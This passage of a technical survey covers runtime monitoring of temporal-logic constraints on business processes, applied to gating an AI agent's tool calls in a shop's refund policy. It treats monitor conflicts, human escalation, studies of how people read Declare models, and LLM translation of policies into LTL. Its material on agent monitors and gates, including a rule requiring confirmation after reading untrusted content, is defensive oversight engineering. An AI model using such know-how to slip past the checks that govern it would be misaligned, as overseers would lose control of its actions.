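### Conflicts during a run

Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, use a shipping example to show how monitors that check each rule separately can miss a conflict between rules. A ship may travel by engine or by sail, but not both. A ship that moors must travel by engine at some point, before or after mooring. Suppose a ship moors and then travels under sail. The mooring rule is violated for now, since a later engine journey would satisfy it, and the rule against using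 both is satisfied for now. No continuation can satisfy both rules, but the separate monitors don't report a permanent violation until one of the rules is permanently broken.

Maggi and colleagues detect the conflict immediately with a joint automaton for all the constraints. To show which constraints are responsible, they also build a "colored" automaton, whose states record the verdict on each constraint. For the three constraints in their shipping model, the colored automaton has twelve states instead of five.

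They call a set of constraints conflicting when no continuation satisfies all of them, none is permanently violated on its own, and removing any one ends the conflict. Such a set is a minimal unsatisfiable core given what has already happened. Its constraints receive "in conflict", a verdict added to the usual four.

Maggi, Montali and colleagues write in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic* that once the colored automaton is built, a monitor processes each event in constant time, regardless of the number of constraints. Building the automaton is the computationally demanding step.

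A gate with a joint automaton can refuse any call after which the rules can no longer all hold. If the rules are consistent at the start, the agent's own calls cannot cause a conflict, but events outside the gate's control still can. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* gives an example with two rules: a customer who pays for a registration must later get a ticket, and nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. A customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels. The cancellation does not change the verdict on any individual rule, but the two rules can no longer both hold. A gate on the agent's calls could not have stopped the customer from cancelling, so someone has to decide which rule to break.

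### Deciding which rule gives way

If someone finds a contradiction before the rules go into use, the simplest repair is to delete some of the rules. Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving inconsistencies and redundancies in declarative process models*, automated this for constraints mined from recorded traces, which can contradict each other so that the model accepts no trace. Their technique guarantees a consistent model. The framework in *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models* uses minimal correction sets, which are sets of constraints that restore consistency when removed and contain no constraint that could have been kept. If there are several, it removes the set with the lowest total relevance score.

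Automatic deletion is risky for a safety policy. In the example with two cores, deleting precedence(A, R) alone makes refunds possible again, because that rule belongs to both cores. Any other repair that keeps existence(R) has to delete two rules. A program that deleted as few rules as possible would therefore remove precedence(A, R), which requires a supervisor's approval. Relevance scores would prevent this only if they ranked the approval rule high enough.

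In both refund cases, the clash comes from a rule that is broader than its author intended, so rewriting it is better than deleting it. The separation of duties concerns people, and a language with data can require that the person who pays differ from the person who approved. The limit on notices can have an exception that allows another notice if a refund has come in between:

G(N → ¬X(¬R U N))

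This formula rejects ⟨V, N, N⟩ but accepts ⟨V, N, L, A, R, N⟩. When combined with response(R, N), it no longer forbids refunds after a notice.

The author can set priorities in advance for conflicts that arise during a run. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints* introduces constraints that refer to the verdicts on other constraints. To give φ priority over ψ, the author requires φ to hold whenever the two together have become permanently violated. From that point, the monitor follows φ alone. The author can also specify a compensation, something the agent must do after a permanent violation. For example, if a customer has both got a ticket and cancelled, someone must return the ticket. The shop could similarly require the agent to cancel a customer's store credit if the customer has also received a refund.

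*Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (Alman, Maggi and colleagues, 2021) instead assigns a cost to violating each specification. In its example, a patient has a stomach ulcer and a blood clot. The ulcer guideline prescribes amoxicillin if a test for bacteria is positive, and the clot guideline lists warfarin as one of three treatments. A third rule forbids combining the two drugs because of the risk of bleeding. If the test is positive and the doctor has chosen warfarin, one of the three specifications must be violated. Violating the drug rule has the highest cost, and skipping amoxicillin also has a high cost. Departing from the clot guideline has a lower cost because other anticoagulants exist.

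The monitor calculates two numbers for each state of the joint automaton. The current cost is the total cost of the specifications that would be violated if the run ended there. The best cost is the lowest current cost the run can still reach, including by stopping immediately. The monitor then recommends next actions that keep the best cost reachable.

Suppose the shop keeps its original limit of one notice and assigns a penalty of 5 to an unannounced refund and 1 to a surplus notice. After ⟨V, N, L, A, R⟩, stopping incurs a penalty of 5 and sending a second notice incurs 1, so the monitor recommends the notice. Before the refund, the lowest possible penalty is 0, which the agent achieves by never issuing the refund. The shop would need another rule that penalizes withholding an approved refund. Penalties also add up, so six violations at 1 each outweigh one at 5. An author who wants a serious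 rule to prevail over any number of minor ones has to set the penalties far enough apart.

The system can also refer the conflict to a person. Alman and colleagues want medical experts to learn of a conflict promptly, along with the alternatives and their drawbacks, so that the experts can decide. If ContrAgent escalated rejected calls in the refund case, the employee would see only the second notice, after the agent had already paid. A joint monitor could refer the case before the payment and show the employee the two conflicting rules.

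After a constraint is broken, the monitor still has to check the others. The simplest strategy in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic* is to ignore the broken constraint for the rest of the run.

### Deadlocks and unreachable steps in workflows

Workflows have similar faults. A case can deadlock, meaning that no transition can fire although the case is unfinished, and a net can contain steps that no case reaches. A program that lists the reachable states soon finds the deadlock in the faulty refund net, where L and A compete for a single token. An agent that is both required and forbidden to send a notice is stuck in much the same way.

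Soundness, the standard test for workflows, rules out both faults. Consistency requires only one acceptable trace, so anyone writing constraints has to test for dead activities separately.

Checking soundness by listing states can take exponential time, because parallel branches multiply the number of states. Van der Aalst showed in 1998 that a program can check soundness in polynomial time for free-choice nets, in which transitions that compete for a token have exactly the same input places. The five-step refund sequence is a free-choice net, with or without the branch for refusals.

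This form of soundness ignores data, but Alman and colleagues' monitor also has to handle deadlocks caused by conditions on the data. If one branch of the refund process is for amounts below $50 and the other is for amounts above $50, a refund of exactly $50 can follow neither branch, even though the net is sound without these conditions.

Checking each workflow separately also misses clashes between them. A doctor can complete either the ulcer guideline or the clot guideline on its own. Even a check that the two guidelines and the drug rule are consistent together would find no problem, because patients who test negative for the bacteria do not need amoxicillin. The conflict appears only when a patient tests positive and the doctor has chosen warfarin.

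## How well people read constraint models compared with workflows

A solver can show that two rules conflict, but somebody at the shop has to read the policy and judge whether the runs it permits are the ones the shop wants. Researchers in business process management have therefore tested how well people understand constraint models, and whether they understand workflows any better.

### A prediction from research on programming

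For years, supporters of workflows and constraint models argued over their merits without much evidence. In 2009, *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages*, by Fahland, Luebke and colleagues, based its predictions on research into how people understand computer programs. Readers can easily find sequential information, such as what comes directly before or after a step, in programs that list their instructions in order. Programs that state conditions make it easy to find circumstantial information, such as which combination of circumstances leads to an outcome. The theory behind these findings is that a notation suits a question if the reader needs few mental steps to answer it. Fahland and colleagues therefore expected workflows to help with questions about sequence and constraints to help with questions about conditions.

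The refund policy shows why this is plausible. A reader of the workflow can follow an arrow to see what the agent may do directly after the order lookup, while a reader of the constraints has to check which tools all four rules allow. But the constraints make it easier to check whether a refund always requires an approval, because the reader only has to look up precedence(A, R). In a large workflow, the reader has to trace every path to R.

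### The same four processes in both notations

Pichler, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages*, tested the prediction on students in Berlin and Innsbruck. They drew each of four processes both as a workflow in BPMN, the standard diagram notation, and as constraints in ConDec, the early version of Declare. They labelled activities with random letters so that students couldn't answer from knowledge of the business. Each of the 27 students in the analysis read two workflows and two constraint models, and answered four questions about sequence and four about conditions for each model.

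| Questions about | Workflows: correct out of 4 | Constraints: correct out of 4 | Workflows: minutes | Constraints: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 3.26 | 2.61 | 1.91 | 2.21 |
| Conditions | 2.87 | 2.44 | 2.06 | 2.79 |
| Both kinds | 3.06 | 2.53 | 1.98 | 2.50 |

The students were more accurate and faster with workflows, even on questions about conditions, which should have favoured constraints. The accuracy gap was a little smaller on those questions than on the others, as Fahland and colleagues would expect, but the speed gap was larger. Neither of these differences between question types was statistically significant.

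Pichler and colleagues warn that the students already knew workflows fairly well and had little or no experience with constraints. The students may also have been learning to read constraints during the experiment. Pichler and colleagues also matched the two versions of each process for size. This left out processes where a workflow would have to draw many alternative paths, which is where constraints should help most.

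### Readers look for a sequence

Haisjackl and colleagues asked people with at least some knowledge of Declare to think aloud. In their first study, nine doctoral students and postdocs explained four models of real business processes, with a sheet of template definitions beside them.

The readers looked for a starting point in each model and then described the activities in the order they would presumably happen, although a constraint model may not fix any order. Since the starting points were in the upper left corner, the readers might have started there because of the page layout. In a second study, with 16 readers, Haisjackl and colleagues therefore also printed the models in mirror image, which moved the starting activity to the bottom. Nine readers still began with that activity, and only four began at the top left.

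This habit may explain why four of the nine readers in the first study took precedence(A, B) to mean that B should follow once A has happened, which is what response(A, B) means. The precedence arrow looks much like a workflow arrow, which does mean that B comes next. A manager who misread precedence(A, R) this way would conclude that the agent must pay whenever a supervisor approves, and might not realise that the rule is there to stop unapproved refunds.

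The nine readers rarely mentioned hidden dependencies, which are restrictions that no single constraint imposes on its own. Each reader explained four models, all with hidden dependencies, but readers mentioned one in only 8 of the 36 explanations, and five of those 8 were of the smallest model. Haisjackl and colleagues had asked only for a rough explanation, though, so some readers may have noticed a dependency and thought it too obvious to mention.

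### Breaking one rule and satisfying all of them

In the second study, 16 doctoral students, postdocs and professors answered direct questions about such details. They worked with two models, one of bug fixing in a software company and one of a worker's duties at an electronics company. The models had 12 to 24 activities and 18 to 25 constraints, and the readers could look at them throughout.

| Task | Correct answers |
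|---|---|
| Give a trace that breaks the rules | 62 of 64 |
| Give the shortest permitted trace | 27 of 32 |
| Give another permitted trace | 46 of 64 |
| Answer a true-or-false question that involves a hidden dependency | 50 of 64 |

A reader can construct a forbidden trace by breaking one constraint, but a permitted trace has to satisfy every constraint in the model, and each added activity may bring new obligations. Of the 18 wrong answers in the third row, eight left out an activity that had to occur in every run, and six came from trouble with combinations of constraints. One reader, for instance, included "write a test" and forgot that running the test had to come directly afterwards.

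The result for hidden dependencies is weaker than it looks, because a reader who guessed "true" or "false" would be right about half the time. Most wrong answers came from readers who overlooked the dependency. When Haisjackl and colleagues asked the readers to name hidden dependencies themselves, 44 of the 52 they named were real, but five readers named none. Only four readers named real dependencies and no false ones.

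Readers also inferred restrictions that did not exist. One argued that an activity could happen only once because it had to precede another activity that could happen only once. For the refund agent, precedence(A, R) and "at most one R" allow any number of approvals, but this reader's reasoning would allow only one.

Some pairs of constraints between the same two activities were harder to understand than others. One pair in the bug-fixing model required people to write a test before running any, and to run a test directly after each time they wrote one. Thirteen of the 14 readers who discussed this pair understood it. Five readers misread another pair, which required people to run a test directly before and directly after writing code.

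The one reader who misunderstood the first pair suggested merging its two constraints into a chain succession, which would allow a test run only directly after somebody had written a test. Haisjackl and colleagues point out that this would rule out running the test at other times, such as after writing code. Because the second pair requires a test run then, writing code would become a dead activity, one that can never be performed, even though the process is for fixing bugs. The mistake is easy to make because the change looks harmless to anyone who reads only the two constraints involved.

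### What this means for approving an agent's policy

Someone who oversees an agent has to judge whether a particular run broke a rule and whether the rules as a whole permit the right runs. The readers' near-perfect score on forbidden traces is relevant to the first judgement, though they could choose which rule to break. Checking someone else's trace against 25 constraints takes more work, but a monitor can do it without error if the log is complete.

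People have to make the second judgement, and it depends on the skill that readers found harder. A manager can understand each of the shop's four refund constraints and still not notice that together they accept ⟨A, R, N⟩, a refund with no identity check. Readers in the experiments were not asked to find a missing rule, so the scores do not measure how often a reviewer would catch this gap.

Drawing the policy as a workflow would not make the reviewer reliable either. Pichler and colleagues' students got nearly a quarter of the workflow questions wrong, on models that lacked the data conditions a real refund process would have. But a reviewer who overlooks a path in a workflow can still find it by following the arrows. The four constraints don't show the path ⟨A, R, N⟩, so the reviewer has to think of it.

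### Practice and training

In Haisjackl and colleagues' second study, readers with more experience of constraint models tended to answer more accurately. The number of constraint models a reader had analysed correlated with accuracy at 0.76, and the number created at 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match in rank order). For workflow models, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.21, and neither was statistically significant. Knowing workflows therefore seems to help little with constraints, which is a problem for an organisation that plans to rely on its existing process analysts. However, the study had only 16 readers, and it can't show that practice caused the better scores, because people who find constraints easy may also choose to work with them more.

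*Declarative Versus Imperative Business Process Languages* (Silva, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled experiment without the imbalance in experience that had been a problem for Pichler and colleagues. The researchers gave 40 students with no background in process modelling 12 hours of training in each approach, then used test results to form two evenly matched groups. One group modelled a software company's requirements as a workflow, and the other as constraints.

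On average, the workflow group captured 67% of the 14 requirements and the constraint group 60%, which was not a significant difference. The groups also took similar amounts of time to draft the model and enter it into the software, about 66 and 73 minutes.

The students then had to repair their models whenever these gave the wrong verdict on one of five test cases. The groups differed significantly only on the third case, an unusual but legitimate situation, where the workflow group needed about three minutes for the repair and the constraint group eight and a half. On the second case the constraint group was faster on average, at just under six minutes against nearly twelve, but Silva and colleagues did not find this difference significant.

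Equal training may have removed most of the advantage workflows had in Pichler and colleagues' experiment. But the different task could also explain the result, because Silva and colleagues measured how well people build and change models rather than how well they read them. Their students often reported difficulty as the number of rules grew. By contrast, Weber and colleagues (2009), cited by Silva and colleagues, found no evidence that substantially varying the number of constraints affected how well people carried out a process. Working under many rules may be easier than describing everything they permit, because the software can show the available actions at each step.

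### Text, arrows and a redesigned notation

If readers mistake Declare's arrows for workflow arrows, they might understand a plain list of rules better. Haisjackl and Zugal (2014), in *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models*, tested this with nine students, each of whom read one model as a diagram and another as text. The text listed the activities, the constraints, and which constraints applied to each activity.

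The students answered 79% of the questions correctly with diagrams and 74% with text. They also took longer with text (37 minutes against 28 for one model, and 24 against 15 for the other) and rated it as more effort. Haisjackl and Zugal attribute this to split attention, since a reader has to hold part of one list in mind while searching another. The difference in time is more reliable than the difference in accuracy, which amounts to only a few answers and went in opposite directions for the two models. The slower reading matters for agents because developers often write rules as text, in a prompt or a configuration file.

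The other option is to keep the diagram and change the symbols. Blasilli, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the understandability of declarative process discovery results using easyDeclare*, replaced Declare's arrows with plain lines and put all the information about each constraint in a single symbol in the middle of its line. Standard Declare spreads this information along the line, with a dot at one end for the trigger, an arrowhead for the order, and two or three parallel lines for stricter variants.

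Thirty students who knew the Declare templates but neither set of symbols tried both the standard notation and a new one. After a short explanation, most could identify single templates in either one. They did far worse with whole models in the standard notation, averaging 2.9 out of 10 when matching a diagram to its written description, compared with 8.2 in the new notation. The models were small, with seven activities and constraints in total in each.

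This is the largest effect in any of these experiments, but it concerns a narrower skill. Blasilli and colleagues asked the students to recognise which constraints a diagram contained, not to work out which traces those constraints permitted. Better symbols might prevent a reader from mistaking precedence for response, but they don't show that a limit on notices also blocks refunds, because neither notation has a symbol for that restriction.

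### Sub-processes, test cases and simulation

Six of the 16 readers in Haisjackl and colleagues' second study asked for a way to make hidden dependencies explicit. *Discovering hidden dependencies in constraint-based declarative process models for improving understandability*, by De Smedt, De Weerdt and colleagues, describes a tool that finds these dependencies and displays them to the reader. For a refund policy, the tool could show "no refund after a notice" next to the two rules that imply it.

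A designer can also divide a large model into sub-processes, which are smaller models that each appear as a box in the main model. In Haisjackl and colleagues' first study, readers overlooked 27 of 294 activities in undivided models and only 5 of 331 in models with sub-processes. In both versions, readers did not mention about 44% of the constraints on how often an activity must or may occur.

Sub-processes can also shorten a policy. If the shop put refunds and store credit into a sub-process called "pay", the single rule precedence(A, pay) would require an approval before either. But someone who opened only the sub-process would not see that rule.

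Test cases help people change a model. A test case records a run and the verdict it should get, so an author can see at once whether an edit has changed the verdict. Haisjackl and colleagues summarise two experiments. In the first, test cases reduced mental effort and increased confidence but did not improve accuracy. In the replication, accuracy improved too. A test case for a bug fix that includes writing code would have exposed the faulty merger of the two constraints.

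Simulation lets readers try out runs that nobody has written down. Much of the research on it uses Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs, a constraint notation with a few core relations instead of Declare's many templates. In *A Framework for Enhancing the Modeling and Comprehension of Declarative Process Models*, Abbad Andaloussi (2021) explains that readers must track how each constraint affects every activity, which soon exceeds their working memory. A simulator does part of this tracking by showing which activities are possible after each step.

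Abbad Andaloussi and colleagues tracked the eye movements of domain experts and IT specialists as they answered questions with a DCR graph, notes linking it to a written description, and a simulator. How people used the three depended on their background and the question. They tended to explore at first and search for specific information later. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't establish how much the simulator improved their answers. It included people from outside process modelling, whereas the accuracy figures from the other experiments all come from students and academics.

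A simulator shows only the runs its user thinks to try. A manager who plays through a routine refund will see nothing wrong, because the gap appears only if the agent skips the identity check. A program can choose the runs instead, for example by listing the shortest permitted traces that contain an irreversible action. For the four refund constraints, the first trace listed would be ⟨A, R, N⟩, and the manager would only have to notice that the identity check is missing.

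## Writing constraints: human errors and machine translation

When a manager notices that the rules permit ⟨A, R, N⟩, someone still has to write the missing constraint. That person can fill in a template, write a formula or ask a language model for one. Any of these methods can produce a rule that looks right but gives the wrong verdict on some runs.

### How often people get formulas wrong

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested how well people understand linear temporal logic on infinite traces. Participants explained formulas in English, decided whether a trace satisfied a formula, and wrote formulas for English sentences. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. In a preliminary round, 90 students wrote questions and answered each other's. The team then tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some temporal logic,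 and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues set similar tasks in LTLf. They tested two classes of students who had just had lectures on LTLf, and people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics. They also tested newcomers on the infinite-trace logic before and after a lecture.

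| Group | Matching traces: wrong | Reading formulas: wrong | Writing formulas: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2022 study | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2022 study | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 study | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students, LTLf | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, LTLf | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents, LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 newcomers before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
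| 24 newcomers after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The 2022 study's trace-matching figures count only answers that fitted a known misconception. The questions varied between groups, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the groups, but every group did worst at writing formulas. Trace matching was easiest, partly because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time.

The symposium respondents did worse than the LTLf students, but most answered at a busy conference, without a refresher, and fewer than half called themselves knowledgeable about LTLf. Still, experience doesn't prevent errors. The 2022 study began after two of its authors heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing temporal logic to a research audience. Nobody else seemed to notice. Patrizi's slides contain a similar mistake, using the strong "next" in a prohibition.

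### The main errors

The table restates the commonest errors with the refund tools. S is a tool that checks the delivery status.

| Error | Intended rule | Formula written | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed "always" | Notify after every refund | R → F N | Accepts ⟨A, R⟩ |
| Assumed "eventually" | Notify after every refund | G(R → N) | Rejects ⟨A, R, N⟩ |
| Misread "until" | No refund before an approval | ¬R U A | Rejects ⟨V, L, N⟩ |
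| Unrestricted beginning | Exactly one refund | F(R ∧ X G ¬R) | Accepts ⟨A, R, R, N⟩ |
| Stretched "next" | No three lookups in a row | G ¬X X X L | Accepts ⟨L, L, L⟩ |
| Forgotten end of trace | After a status check, do one other thing, then check again | G(S → X(¬S ∧ X S)) | Rejects every run with an S |

Leaving out "always" was the most frequent writing error in the 2022 study. Without the "always" operator, G, the formula R → F N applies only to the first action. Runs rarely begin with a refund, so a monitor would report almost every run as satisfactory, whether or not the agent notified anyone.

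Leaving out "eventually" has the opposite effect. G(R → N) requires the notification at the same step as the refund. The agent performs only one action per step, so the formula forbids all refunds. The shop would discover this error at the first blocked refund, but might not notice a missing "always" for months.

About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who spoke aloud wrongly thought that "φ until ψ" could be true even if ψ never happened. Two of the researchers made the same mistake. Some participants also believed that φ must stop when ψ begins, so that "red until green" would fail if the red light stayed on after the green one came on.

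Fourteen people in the 2024 study, including some from the symposium, took the faulty formula for "exactly one refund" to be correct. They presumably had the first refund in mind, but any refund can satisfy F, so the formula accepts ⟨A, R, R, N⟩ because no refund follows the second. The formula also wrongly rejects ⟨A, R⟩, where the only refund is the last action, because the strong "next" requires another action after it.

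Newcomers mistakenly used a chain of "next" operators to cover a span of several actions. X X X L refers only to the action three steps later, so the formula in the table bans lookups from the fourth action onwards and allows three in a row at the start.

The status-check formula works on an endless trace. On a finite one, each check requires another two steps later, so no run can contain a check, which makes S a dead activity. Seven answers in the 2024 study did not account for this when describing the same formula for a red light. Using the weak "next" everywhere is not a safe fix. Nine answers used it for a light that is on, then off, then keeps alternating, so their formulas accepted a trace with a single step.

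Greenman and colleagues point out that their participants worked without the tools engineers normally have. A solver could have exposed the dead status check, but it could not have detected that the shop wanted R → F N to apply to every refund.

### Four readings of one sentence

Even an author who places every operator correctly has to decide what the policy means. The retail policy behind Agent-C's tests requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity "before proceeding with any task". Let K be a search of the product catalogue, and let W be any of the actions that concern an order (L, A, R and N). This requirement has at least four readings.

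| Reading | Constraint | ⟨K⟩ | ⟨K, V, L, N⟩ | ⟨V, L, N, L, N⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The identity check is the first tool call | V | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| The check comes before any work on an order | (¬W U V) ∨ G ¬W | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Every run includes a check, before any work on an order | ¬W U V | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Every order lookup needs a new check | alternate precedence(V, L) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

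The full policy puts the check at the beginning of the conversation and lets the agent handle several requests from one customer, which favours the first reading and excludes the fourth. But under the first reading, someone who only wants to know whether a kettle comes in blue has to identify themselves, which the shop may not have intended.

Kamath and colleagues formalise the sentence with their rule for opening orders. The rule covers only one tool, so other tools need their own rules. Its conditions on the check's result and the order's owner are sensible, but neither is in the sentence, so the rule's writer had to add them.

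### Templates and specification patterns

Templates prevent most of the operator errors. Someone who chooses response(R, N) can't forget the "always", because an expert has already written the formula. Dwyer and colleagues (1999) applied the same idea to temporal logic in general, with specification patterns drawn from academic and industrial examples. An author combines a pattern, such as absence, existence, precedence or response, with a scope, which is the part of the trace the pattern covers. Declare's standard templates, by contrast, always cover the whole trace.

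Suppose the shop wants no refunds while a ticket is closed. Z closes a ticket and O reopens it. The author chooses "absence of R" and then has to pick a scope:

- between Z and O: G((Z ∧ F O) → (¬R U O))
- after Z until O: G(Z → ((¬R U O) ∨ G ¬R))

The first scope applies only if the ticket is eventually reopened, so it accepts ⟨Z, R⟩, a refund on a ticket that stays closed. A gate would allow this refund and later refuse to reopen the ticket, because reopening would make the refund a violation. The second scope blocks the refund. The two names sound almost alike, so an author who doesn't check the formulas could easily choose the wrong one.

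A fixed catalogue of patterns also can't cover every sentence. NL2LTL, a program that matches English to predefined patterns such as Declare's, correctly translated only 2.7% of a "hard" set of 36 sentences, according to figures reproduced in *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026). Patterns that contain only action names also can't express conditions such as whose order the agent opens.

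### Rules written by language models

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the policy. The prompt included the tools, detailed instructions and a finished rule for cancelling orders, which already checked ownership and required the customer's confirmation. The researchers then used the new rules to control an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B. The agent complied with the policy in every ordinary retail task and completed 42.11% of them, the same results as with the handwritten rules.

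Rules with equal scores can still differ. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile and call both correct. The handwritten rule requires the profile's ID to match the ID returned by the identity check. The machine-written rule accepts any ID, so on its own it would let a customer who has passed the check see somebody else's profile.

The machine-written rule also lists six requirements, each to open the profile before using a particular order tool, but joins them with "or". If the agent never uses one of the tools, it automatically meets that tool's requirement and so satisfies the whole list, which can fail only if the agent uses all six. The reported test was unlikely to reveal either weakness because ordinary customers ask about their own accounts.

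In ContrAgent, a language model first turns each sentence into a formula with placeholders, and ordinary code then replaces the placeholders with predicates from a fixed list. The system translates the formula back into English for a person to check. Xiao and colleagues had people inspect all the rules used in their experiments, and they left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

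In one of their own examples, the formula doesn't match the English rule, which is the kind of error a reviewer has to look for. The rule requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get a new confirmation before sending anything. The printed formula, (¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send, omits the reading condition. It therefore blocks an unconfirmed send even when the agent has read nothing untrusted. It also accepts ⟨confirm, read, send⟩, where the confirmation comes before the agent reads the untrusted content. The formula G(read → ((¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send)) handles both cases correctly.

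A faithful translation back into English would be "send nothing before a confirmation", and a careful reviewer would notice that the reading is missing. But if the model doing the translation has the original sentence in its input, it may repeat that sentence, which would hide the error.

### Measured accuracy

Reported accuracy depends heavily on which sentences are tested and how the output is scored. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) presents Req2LTL, which uses a language model to break a requirement into parts and then assembles the formula from them. On three academic benchmarks, it reproduced the reference formula exactly in 94.5% to 96.7% of cases. These formulas are short and regular, and even NL2LTL, which failed on nearly all the hard sentences, scored around 90%.

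Exact matching also marks a correct formula wrong if it is written differently from the reference. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) instead uses an automatic checker to test whether the two formulas accept exactly the same traces. This is fairer, but it still assumes that the reference captures the only correct meaning.

Andresel and colleagues measured how much that assumption matters on the 36 hard sentences. Their system adds similar solved examples to the prompt of a small model, Qwen2.5-14B. It matched the expert's reading of 75% of the sentences, but only 50% after the researchers removed examples with the same structure as the test sentences. Five of the 18 mismatches were other plausible readings, and accepting them raised the score from 50% to 64%.

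Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) report the most relevant test for policy authors in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They had six general-purpose models each translate 15 requirements from real specification documents five times, then judged all 450 formulas by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, and the weakest, GPT 5-mini, 63%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

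How hard a requirement looked was a poor predictor of whether the models would translate it correctly. All six models translated a long requirement about retrying a failed connection correctly every time, but only 17% of attempts at a short one were correct. The short requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A typical translation permitted the override outside those conditions but did not forbid it under them. In the shop example, the same mistake would be to translate "refunds are allowed except while the account is on hold" as "if the account is not on hold, refunds are permitted". This formula allows a refund during a hold, which the rule is meant to prevent. Four of the six models failed in all five attempts, so asking them again would not have helped.

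### Whether translation removes the difficulty

Models can take over much of the work of writing constraints. They don't need a course in temporal logic, and their first-attempt error rates of 17% to 37% are in the same range as the researchers' 28% and the symposium respondents' 34%, although the tasks were different. If models stop misplacing operators, most of the errors in Greenman and colleagues' catalogue will no longer matter to policy authors.

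That would still leave the choice between the four readings of the identity rule. A model can list the readings or guess the most likely one, but the shop has to decide whether anonymous visitors may search the catalogue. The shop can record such decisions to guide later translations. Andresel and colleagues found that changing the formula stored with a similar example steered the model towards the matching reading of a new sentence.

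Someone also has to catch the remaining mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa note that picking the right formula from several candidates would probably take some familiarity with temporal logic, which translation was supposed to make unnecessary. They suggest reading the model's explanations and using ltl2timeline, a program that draws a formula as a timeline. Explanations are easy to read, but if the model has misinterpreted a sentence, its explanation of the wrong formula may still be convincing.

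Consistency checks offer limited help. In one of Andresel and colleagues' tests, the model translated "no request shall be granted" as "no request is ever made". The solver reported that this conflicted with another rule, which requires some request to be made. But the original requirements also contradicted each other, so the report alone could not show that the translation was wrong.

### Asking about runs instead of formulas

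A manager can choose between rules without seeing any formulas by judging example traces. Given two candidates φ and ψ, a program looks for a trace that satisfies exactly one of them, which is a trace that satisfies (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ). It can build the automaton for this formula and take the shortest path to an accepting state. If there is no such path, the candidates are equivalent. LLMon, a system that Andresel and colleagues describe, uses such distinguishing traces to help users settle ambiguous requirements.

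Two questions are enough for the identity rule. The program first shows the manager the run ⟨K⟩, in which the agent searches the catalogue for someone it hasn't identified, and the manager says whether the agent may do this. If the manager says no, the program shows ⟨K, V, L, N⟩ to separate the first reading from the third. If the manager says yes, it shows ⟨V, L, N, L, N⟩ to separate the second from the fourth.

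Matching traces to formulas was the easiest task in Greenman and colleagues' studies. The manager's task should be easier still because it involves no formula, but neither study tested the manager's task. The runs also have to show more than tool names, or the manager cannot see that the agent identified one customer and opened another's profile.

The method compares only the candidates it receives. If every candidate permits refunds during a hold, no distinguishing trace will reveal the mistake. The misconception catalogue could supply further candidates. Greenman and colleagues recommend that tools look for predictable errors and ask users whether they meant what they wrote. Given R → F N, a program could add the missing "always", find that ⟨A, R⟩ satisfies the original but violates the new version, and ask the manager whether the agent may pay a refund without telling anyone.

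## What process mining shows about declarative models in practice

A shop that wants constraints for its refund agent can also start from its own records. If employees have always checked a customer's identity before paying a refund, a program can find that pattern and propose precedence(V, R), which is not among the shop's four constraints. Researchers in process mining have built such programs since the late 2000s and tried them on records from hospitals, banks and town halls. These records, called event logs, contain one trace for each case.

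### From a log to a list of constraints

The basic method is to insert every pair of activities into every two-place template and check each resulting constraint against the log. A log with 20 activities has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so ten templates produce 3,800 candidates. Maggi, Bose and van der Aalst (2012), in *Efficient Discovery of Understandable Declarative Process Models from Event Logs*, also pair each activity with itself, which would make 4,000. Templates with more places produce far more candidates. With 30 activities, a single four-place template has 810,000.

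Maggi and colleagues shorten the search by building candidate constraints only from sets of activities that occur together in enough traces. In simulated insurance claims with 15 activities, requiring activities to occur together in 40% of traces reduced the candidates for a template with two activity slots from 225 to 126 on average, and for a template with four slots from 50,625 to 8,800.

The shortcut is risky for anyone looking for safety rules. If only one run in five includes a refund, a 40% threshold removes every constraint about refunds before the program tests any of them. It also removes not-coexistence(R, C), because two actions that exclude each other never occur together. Maggi and colleagues suggest treating the absence of an action as an item too, so that the program can detect that runs with a refund have no store credit.

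The program then scores the candidates and keeps those above a threshold. The usual scores are support and confidence, but as *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) notes, the literature defines both in two different ways. Suppose a log has ten runs. Five contain no refund, four contain one refund followed by a notification, and the last is ⟨V, L, A, R, N, R⟩, in which nobody announced the second refund. The constraint response(R, N) then gets these scores:

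| Score | Counting runs | Counting refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 4 of the 10 runs contain a refund and satisfy the rule: 0.40 | 5 of the 6 refunds have a later notification: 0.83 |
| Confidence | 4 of the 5 runs with a refund satisfy the rule: 0.80 | 0.83, multiplied by the half of all runs that contain a refund: 0.42 |

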